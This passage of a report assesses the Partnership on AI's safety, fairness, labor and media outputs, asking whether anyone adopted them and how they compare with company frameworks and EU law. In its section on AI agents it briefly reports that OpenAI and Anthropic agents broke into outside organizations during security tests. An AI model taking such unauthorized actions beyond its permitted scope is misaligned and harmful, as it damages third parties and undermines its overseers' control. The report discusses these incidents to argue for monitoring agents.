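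Sharing responsibility also makes it easier to avoid. The provider can point to its license, the hosting service to the user who uploaded the model, and the app developer to the provider's filters. PAI recognized that responsibility could fall "through the cracks" and called for better communication between the companies, but it put no one in charge of the response. The workshop had set out to determine which of the companies were best suited to carry out particular measures, and PAI still listed that as an unanswered question.

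The report also did not fill the main gap in the 2023 guidance. PAI acknowledged that nobody had yet specified the risk thresholds that would count against releasing a model's weights, and noted that governments and companies had made shared thresholds a priority at the Seoul summit.

### Evidence that anyone used it

A catalogue listing shows that people can find the guidance, and a citation shows that someone knew about it, but neither shows that a company adopted it. There is less evidence for stricter standards of use, such as adoption.

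The OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI has an entry on the guidance that uses the Partnership on AI's own description. The entry includes an invitation for users of the guidance to describe their experience, but in June 2026 it still showed no examples. The OECD says it does not vet or endorse the tools in the catalogue.

The clearest citation is in Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief published within two months of the guidance. It briefly mentions PAI's advice against open release of the most capable models, alongside the positions of several governments. But the researchers argued that policy should support open models, so they were reporting PAI's view without adopting it.

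On its anniversary timeline, the Partnership on AI (PAI) claims that five US government bodies cited its policy work in 2024, including NIST, the State Department and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). It doesn't name the documents or the PAI work they cited. Some may well have cited the guidance, but the NTIA could also have drawn on the comments PAI sent it about open models, *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024). An NTIA policy specialist had also given the opening remarks at the April workshop.

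PAI's annual report for 2025 is more specific about NIST, but it says NIST cited a different work, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*. That work examines how companies record the effects of their models after release.

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley has written a detailed risk profile that adapts NIST's framework to general-purpose AI. The visible influence here went from Berkeley to the Partnership on AI (PAI). The frontier checklist, PAI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, refers providers to a draft of the profile for help with security testing, and Anthony Barrett of the Berkeley center served on PAI's working group. A later citation of PAI in the profile would therefore be weak evidence of PAI's wider influence.

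Evidence of adoption is even harder to find. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) called the July report "an important step forward" but did not announce any change to GitHub's own rules. None of the ten supporters PAI quotes on the guidance website says their organization follows the guidance. PAI's timeline names organizations that used its work on data workers, publication norms and synthetic media, but none that used the deployment guidance.

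PAI had planned yearly public reports that could have filled this gap. Its *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page lists six posts, the last from November 26, 2024. Judging by their titles, none is a company's account of using the guidance.

Many companies do some of what PAI recommends, such as red teaming and publishing information about their models, but this doesn't show that they got the idea from PAI. Employees of the main developers helped write the guidance, and PAI wanted it to draw on practices already emerging inside their companies, so a company could follow much of it without having read it.

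PAI has since found a better way to measure what companies do. For a 2026 report, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how well 13 model providers documented their models' effects, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They looked at four practices, including whether providers shared usage information and whether they reported incidents and policy violations. The deployment guidance also covers both subjects. Such a review can show whether practice is improving, but not whether PAI caused the improvement.

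PAI also plans a public site where organizations report their actions and results, and an annual study of whether those actions have an effect. Such evidence about the deployment guidance would have been most useful in 2024 and 2025, when companies and governments were still deciding their own rules.

### Company policies, safety institutes and EU law

Several large developers now have their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, a month before PAI released the guidance, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. These frameworks generally tie a company's precautions to what its models can do in tests. If a model can give substantial help with a biological weapon, for example, the company may have to improve its security or restrict access before going further.

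PAI left out this kind of threshold. A company can also order its employees to follow its framework and delay a release when they find a problem, which PAI cannot do. But the same company sets the threshold, usually interprets the results and can rewrite the framework when it becomes inconvenient, while PAI's process at least gave outsiders a say in the text.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Like PAI, the Forum can't force a member to delay a model, but it can ask its members to work together on technical problems they might not want to discuss in front of advocacy groups or the public. In its frontier checklist, PAI refers providers to the Forum for help developing evaluations and ways to assess new risks. The referral made sense because the Forum's members had the models and the technical staff, but it left some of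 the most important details to a group without civil society members.

Government safety institutes can check some of what companies claim. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and the US and other countries soon followed. Their staff test models, sometimes before release, whereas the Partnership on AI (PAI) mostly relies on what companies publish. Access has usually depended on agreements with developers, so the institutes often can't demand it. PAI lists the Korea AI Safety Institute among its 2025 partners.

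The European Union can go furthest. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of their training content using a template from the EU's AI Office (Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*). Providers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to publish the summary.

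Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* gives as examples risks to fundamental rights and safety, and "potential loss of control". PAI's 2023 map of risks did not include loss of control.

Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* (2025) explains that companies that sign the Code and comply with it count as complying with the corresponding parts of the law. Providers that don't sign must still obey the Act. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and include fines, which may be lower for companies that follow the Code, according to Captain Compliance's *EU Commission’s Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Models*.

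PAI tried to influence the Code and lists its contribution to the drafting among its achievements for 2025. In November 2024 it had advised the EU to revise its rules regularly, adjust them to the model and type of release, and look beyond model providers. The EU treats models differently according to their capabilities and openness, but PAI can't take much credit for that, because in December 2023 Stanford HAI was already describing an exemption in the draft law for open models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating point operations, a measure of computation. PAI may have influenced the Code's details, but that is much harder to trace.

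The guidance still covers some things that a safety framework might not, such as a living wage for data workers and an assessment of severe risks to jobs. It can also reach companies outside the EU and small developers without a policy team. But a large provider in 2026 has to satisfy the AI Office and its own framework first, and has little reason to consult a voluntary list from 2023.

### AI agents

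In the same November 2024 post that offered advice to the EU, PAI announced that its next focus would be AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In July 2026, the latest update on the deployment guidance website was two years old, and PAI's tool for generating guidelines still addressed only model providers.

PAI published three reports on agents in September 2025, according to its *AI Agents* page. The first, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, came from its safety program. Its premise is that a person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may already have sent the money or deleted the file. PAI wants companies to detect some failures while the agent is still working, and the report offers a way to decide when this matters most. The other two reports cover international governance and the questions policymakers need to answer.

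In Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change*, the safety team described the first report as the start of a larger framework for monitoring agents. A later report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that the software frameworks people use to build agents don't consistently produce the records businesses need to monitor them. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, for instance, its owner may not be able to tell which instruction or document led to the mistake.

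PAI has also worked on AI assurance, which means testing and auditing systems so that others have good reason to trust them. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, presented two papers on the subject in February 2026, one about the gap between richer and poorer countries (Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026)).

By mid-July 2026, Madhulika Srikumar, who leads PAI's safety program, had warned businesses not to wait for a "high-profile public failure" before building systems to monitor their AI agents. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, she argued that restrictions on an agent only help with failures that someone has predicted, while monitoring can catch failures that no one predicted.

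That month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests the company had set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026.

These incidents support PAI's decision to work on monitoring, and they also show how much the deployment guidance had missed. In the frontier checklist, PAI tells companies to prevent leaks and unauthorized access when outsiders evaluate a model. This guards against theft but does not protect other organizations from what the model might do. PAI's 2023 guidelines on monitoring and incident reporting did not cover models that companies kept in-house.

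PAI does not appear to have publicly taken part in the response. According to an August 2026 Fortune article, OpenAI, the research group Redwood, and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR published reports on the Hugging Face attack. On November 5, 2026, PAI's home page featured its work on agents and the deployment guidance but did not mention the break-ins. PAI may have commented elsewhere or talked to its partners privately, and a small nonprofit was unlikely to lead a technical investigation. Still, OpenAI was a PAI partner and had helped write the guidance, so PAI had an obvious occasion to ask publicly what its partners would change.

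## Results of the fairness, labor and media programs compared

In 2024 Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and a dozen other organizations published accounts of how they had used PAI's framework for synthetic media. PAI's safety program has produced nothing comparable, and in 2024 no company was saying publicly that it followed PAI's deployment guidance. Some of the fairness and labor outputs had no more visible effect than the safety ones, so the difference in results isn't explained very well by the common view that fairness, labor and media work dominated PAI and left safety on the margins. That view of PAI was roughly true in 2019 and much less so later.

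### Four outputs from the other programs

The earliest of the four concerned software that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. A judge may consider the score when deciding on bail or a sentence. In April 2019, PAI published a report that called these tools immature and set baseline requirements for anyone who wanted to keep using them. The *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) quotes a Bloomberg article on one of the report's findings, that many places had not properly settled how much weight a judge or parole board should give the score.

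A year later PAI applied the same reasoning to PATTERN, a program that predicts rearrest. Attorney General William Barr had made PATTERN scores one of six factors for deciding which federal prisoners to move to home confinement during the COVID-19 pandemic, and anyone who scored above "minimum" would not get priority. An earlier version of PATTERN had given the minimum score to 30% of white men but only 7% of African American men. PAI argued that PATTERN should not be used for this purpose, partly because it predicts arrests rather than crimes, let alone crimes committed at home during a pandemic. In its 2020 annual report, PAI called this "taking a stand" but did not claim that the government changed its policy.

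ABOUT ML, which began in 2019, deals with documentation. If a team records a model's training data and intended purpose, later users can check whether the model suits their needs. PAI's main text, the ABOUT ML Reference Document, sets out goals for this transparency and suggests ways to reach them. The UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), the software company Intuit, and Biologit, which monitors the safety of medicines, tried the approach in pilot projects. An OCHA team leader said in Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) that working with PAI had helped his team see where it could improve its documentation guidance.

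ABOUT ML also has the clearest government citations. In 2022 the White House used it as an example in its non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. PAI also says that the National Security Council cited ABOUT ML in recommendations to Congress. The document PAI links to does cite ABOUT ML, but it came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary advisory body with much less power than the Council. PAI repeated the mistake on its tenth-anniversary timeline.

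The synthetic media framework appeared in February 2023. It covers images, audio and video made or altered with AI, and it divides responsibility among tool builders, content creators and distributors. Among other practices, it recommends getting consent from the people shown and telling the audience that the content is synthetic. The ten founding supporters were Adobe, the BBC, Bumble, CBC/Radio-Canada, D-ID, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia, TikTok and the human rights group WITNESS. By the end of the year there were 18, including Google and Meta, according to Partnership on AI's *Meeting the Moment* (2024).

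PAI required each supporter of the framework to write a case study on applying it, and published 16 in 2024. The first set dealt with transparency, consent and harmful uses, and the second with labels and other signals that an audience can see. PAI's timeline describes these as reports from 16 organizations on "their adoption" of the framework, but PAI wrote one of them itself. Google and two nonprofits, Meedan and Code for Africa, completed the series in 2025.

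The case studies let an outsider compare what a named company said it would do with what it later did. The supporters chose their own examples and wrote their own accounts, so the studies are not independent evidence that anyone behaved better. They also don't show that labels stopped people from being fooled.

PAI claims more for its media work, saying that conversations at its 2019 members' meeting inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops a technical standard for recording where media came from. That may be true, but the influence of a conversation is hard to trace, and PAI is this report's only source for the claim.

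The Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity followed in June 2023. They are meant to help AI developers, employers, unions and policymakers work out how a system would affect the number and quality of jobs, and to give workers a say in its design and use. PAI's original idea was more ambitious. Partnership on AI's *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021) describes work on "shared prosperity targets", verifiable criteria that AI companies would have to meet. PAI's summary of the 2023 guidelines mentions no targets. The safety program similarly changed its "protocols" to "guidance" in 2023.

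Thirteen people and organizations endorsed the guidelines. One was Lama Nachman of Intel, who sat on PAI's board and called them "a helpful resource", but her statement does not commit Intel to anything. The evidence of use is better for another output of PAI's labor program, its 2021 recommendations on how to treat people who label and clean training data. DeepMind worked with PAI in 2022 to put the recommendations into practice, and PAI reports that OpenAI committed to them for GPT-4.

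### The eight outputs side by side

The table puts these four next to the four main safety outputs. An endorsement does not count as adoption.

| Output | Named adopters | Published follow-up by adopters | Citation in law or standards | Still maintained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice report (2019) | None known | None known | None known | No sign of work after 2020 |
| ABOUT ML (from 2019) | OCHA, Intuit and Biologit, as pilots | Three pilot reports, published by PAI | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights; a national security commission | Apparently not; last pilot reports in 2024 |
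| Synthetic media framework (2023) | 18 supporters | Case studies, 2024–2025 | Possibly a NIST draft on synthetic content | Yes |
| Shared prosperity guidelines (2023) | None known | None known | None known | Still promoted; related case studies in 2026 |
| SafeLife (2019) | A few research teams | Research papers, 2020–2022 | None known | No |
| AI Incident Database (2020) | CSET and other researchers | Classifications and studies | NIST's draft Playbook | Yes, outside PAI |
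| Publication white paper (2021) | Meta; *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in part | OPT-175B paper; editorial | None known | No update known |
| Deployment guidance (2023) | None known | None known | Possibly NIST or NTIA documents | Last expanded in 2024 |

The two "possibly" entries come from Partnership on AI's *Principles to Practice* (2025). It links to seven US government documents, none of them laws, that cited PAI in 2024, but does not identify which PAI work each one used. One of the three NIST documents is a draft on synthetic content, so the media framework is the obvious candidate. Another is a draft on the misuse of foundation models, and the NTIA document is about open models, both of which are closer to the safety program.

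The media framework is the only output with a long list of adopters who reported back. Among the other outputs, the safety work did not do consistently better or worse than the rest. The shared prosperity guidelines and the deployment guidance came out within five months of each other, and both have endorsements but no known adopters. The criminal justice report has the fewest entries in the table, although courts are difficult to observe and one may have used the report without telling PAI. The incident database, listed under safety, is probably doing better than any other output in the table.

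### How much of PAI's work was about safety

PAI does not publish spending or staff numbers by program. In 2023, for example, it spent $8 million, of which $5.2 million went to programs, research and policy together. The best available measure is what PAI featured in its annual reports. In the count below, "fairness" includes ABOUT ML and work on inclusion, and "other" includes public policy, philanthropy and advice for businesses that use AI.

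| Year | What the count covers | Safety | Fairness | Labor | Media | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "Signature" works | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | Featured stories | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | Achievements in the chief executive's letter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | New resources described | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | Main features | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | Program sections | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
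| 2025 | Items listed | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | | 5 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

Fairness, labor and media together dominated the count, with 24 of the 38 items, but they were three programs and safety was one. Safety appears almost as often as labor, and a little over half as often as fairness or media. What counts as an item also varies from year to year, and a featured story can represent a week's work or two years of it.

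The imbalance was greatest at the start. In 2019 PAI listed SafeLife under in-house research, while all four of its "signature" projects covered other topics. It announced three fellowships for 2020, on diversity, community engagement and media manipulation, though it also advertised one on publication norms that year. PAI was small enough for a few positions to matter. AI and Faith, a partner organization, put PAI's staff at just over twenty in late 2019.

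Blog posts from this period show a similar pattern. The Partnership on AI (PAI) listed seven for September to December 2019, and only the one on SafeLife was about safety. Of the ten it listed from mid-December 2020 to the end of February 2021, three were on media, two on labor, one on fairness and one on safety (the Meltdown post). These counts leave out the autumn of 2020, when PAI opened the SafeLife leaderboard and launched the incident database, so they understate its safety work.

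The programs are more even when counted by workstream, PAI's name for a continuing project within a program. *Our Resource Library* lists four workstreams under fairness, two under inclusive research and three under labor. The safety program's own page lists four: the incident database, publication norms, model deployment and explainable AI.

Some of these labels are fairly arbitrary. Explainable AI, which tries to show why a system gave a particular answer, is one of the safety program's workstreams, but an older version of PAI's home page put explainability under fairness. The 2024 annual report lists the ABOUT ML pilots under safety. Fairness staff helped with the incident database, and fairness researchers study most of the harms in the 2021 white paper. Reclassifying a few projects could therefore give some support to either the claim that safety was neglected or the claim that it wasn't.

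Events are also hard to divide among the programs. PAI held 25 workshops in 2019 but did not break them down by subject. The safety program probably had the most prominent event of 2023, the launch of the deployment guidance.

### Changes to the list of programs

In mid-2025, the menu on the Partnership on AI (PAI) website had eight entries: Inclusive Research & Design; AI & Media Integrity; AI, Labor, and the Economy; FTA & ABOUT ML (the fairness program); Public Policy; Safety-Critical AI; Philanthropy; and Enterprise. Before the end of the year, PAI renamed "Safety-Critical AI" to "AI Safety" and "AI & Media Integrity" to "AI & Human Connection", and removed the fairness program's entry.

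The Partnership on AI (PAI) still listed Inclusive Research & Design on its menu in February 2026, by which time it had added a European Steering Committee. By August the program was gone, and the menu listed human connection, labor, safety, enterprise AI, policy, philanthropy and the European committee. So within about a year PAI removed both programs devoted to fairness and inclusion from its menu and kept the one devoted to safety.

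PAI said it built the new media program on the old one to ask how AI can support "informed and connected communities". Fairness no longer has its own program, and PAI did not explain that change in its 2025 annual report. Although the menu entries are gone, in 2025 PAI still published guidelines on demographic data and a report on how companies disclose problems such as bias.

Safety is now more visible, at least on the Partnership on AI's home page. Of the six resources featured there in November 2026, three came from the safety program and one each covered media, labor and AI assurance. By contrast, the five newest entries in the organization's *Resource Library* in October 2026 included only one safety report, on monitoring AI agents, and three pieces on how employers can involve workers in decisions about AI.

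PAI's plans don't suggest that safety will become its main focus. Its strategic plan for 2027 to 2031 is about trust in the companies and systems in the AI supply chain, and it emphasizes human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. Two of those three phrases come from the media and labor programs. Safety could easily fit under "trust", but PAI's short description of the plan doesn't mention it.

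### Access Now's resignation and other outside judgments

The best-known criticism of PAI came from Access Now, a human rights group that joined in 2019 and resigned in October 2020. It had written in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were only a first step and that it wanted binding safeguards and ways to enforce them. PAI had never offered anything binding, so some disappointment was likely.

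In its resignation letter, Access Now gave three main reasons:

- Civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" within PAI.
- PAI had not changed the attitudes of member companies or persuaded them to consult civil society systematically.
- Members disagreed so widely that the resulting documents were of little use to a group with firm positions. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and saw no prospect that PAI would support one.

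Terah Lyons responded for PAI in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). She said PAI had only been running programs for two years and that changing an industry takes time. As an example of early progress, she mentioned a deepfake detection competition that PAI helped oversee, with Facebook and Microsoft taking part. She also said PAI's fairness work had influenced companies, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, she said PAI decides case by case where it can have the most impact.

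Lyons was partly right that results would take time. DeepMind's changes for data workers came in 2022 and the media case studies in 2024, and both are the kind of evidence Access Now had said was missing. But nobody outside PAI can check whether it influenced unnamed companies.

PAI's neutrality on facial recognition is harder to accept. In early 2020 it published an educational guide to the technology that did not say whether anyone should use it. Some members, including the ACLU, had led or supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were well-known sellers. That same year, PAI said plainly that the government should not use PATTERN to decide which prisoners to send home. PATTERN may have been the clearer case, but opposing it also did not harm any major corporate member's interests.

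Access Now had asked for red lines, or uses of AI that are ruled out entirely. Critics of the deployment guidance later wanted a threshold at which a company must stop. The two requests were similar, though the people making them had quite different worries, and PAI met neither. A process that depends on agreement between companies and their critics will have difficulty producing firm prohibitions in any program.

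Ben Green, an academic who studies algorithms in government, praised Access Now for speaking out and for "recognizing the power in resigning". Other fairness researchers had better experiences. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a PAI fellow in 2019, said PAI had given her the independence to pursue her own interests, although PAI published the comment in its annual report. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, which have both criticized large technology companies, were still partners in 2025.

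Some other groups left without publicly giving a reason. VentureBeat named Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch as members in October 2020, but neither is on the partner list in the annual report PAI issued the following February. The Electronic Frontier Foundation was no longer on the list for 2023. These groups may have left for practical reasons, such as having no time for meetings.

The evidence of what safety researchers thought of PAI is mostly in what they did. The Center for Human-Compatible AI was a partner in 2019 and still was in 2025, and several safety researchers gave feedback on the 2021 white paper. This suggests that they thought PAI was worth some of their time, but it doesn't show that PAI made AI safer. No safety organization appears to have resigned with a public letter as Access Now did. Safety researchers may have been satisfied with PAI, or they may have expected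 less from it in the first place.

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that PAI's partners knew more about media and labor than about safety. In 2023 PAI had 74 partners from civil society, 26 from universities and 19 from industry, and relatively few could test a large AI model. But a lack of people to consult doesn't seem to have been the problem, because PAI says more than 50 organizations helped develop the media framework and gives the same figure for the deployment guidance.

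Who was able to adopt each text matters more. A broadcaster like the BBC, a dating app like Bumble and a human rights group like WITNESS can all decide how to handle synthetic video, but only a small number of companies train foundation models. The deployment guidance could therefore never have had as varied a list of supporters, though it could have had a short one.

Funders probably influenced which subjects PAI took up. Foundations can pay for specific projects, and at least one company, DeepMind, did so when it underwrote the 2020 fellowship on diversity and inclusion. This is weak evidence against the views that AI laboratories steered PAI toward safety and that only foundations cared about fairness. Without figures by program, it's hard to say more about funders' influence. Even the totals may contain a copying error, because the 2024 annual report gives income as 80% corporate, 14%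 philanthropic and 6% other, and gives exactly the same three percentages for its categories of spending.

Money also can't explain why companies used one finished text, the media framework, and not another, the deployment guidance. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all wrote case studies on the framework, and at about the same time all four had people in the group that drafted the guidance.

A company can follow the media framework by adding a label to a video, and anyone can see whether the label is there. The recommendations on data workers are similarly concrete, because they deal with things like pay and clear instructions. Much of the deployment guidance concerns judgments, such as whether a company has tested a model enough or should release it at all. A satisfying case study about those judgments would be much harder to write, particularly if the company had released the model too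 soon.

Adding a label also burdens a company far less than delaying a release. Companies that compete to release models have an obvious reason not to promise PAI they will wait. The shared prosperity guidelines fit this explanation too, since a business that sells automation may not want to make commitments about jobs. But reluctance can't fully explain the results, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did make commitments about their main business in their own safety frameworks, where they controlled the wording.

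Another, simpler difference was within PAI's control. It asked organizations to sign up to the media framework and required a case study as a condition of support. The labor and deployment texts instead received endorsements, mostly friendly quotations from people who had no obligation to do anything afterward. A stricter condition might have deterred companies and left PAI with fewer quotations, but PAI would have learned in 2023 whether any model provider was prepared to follow the guidance publicly.

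The Global AI Progress Hub, PAI's planned reporting site, is closer to the second approach. PAI "invites" organizations to use it and has not said that any must.
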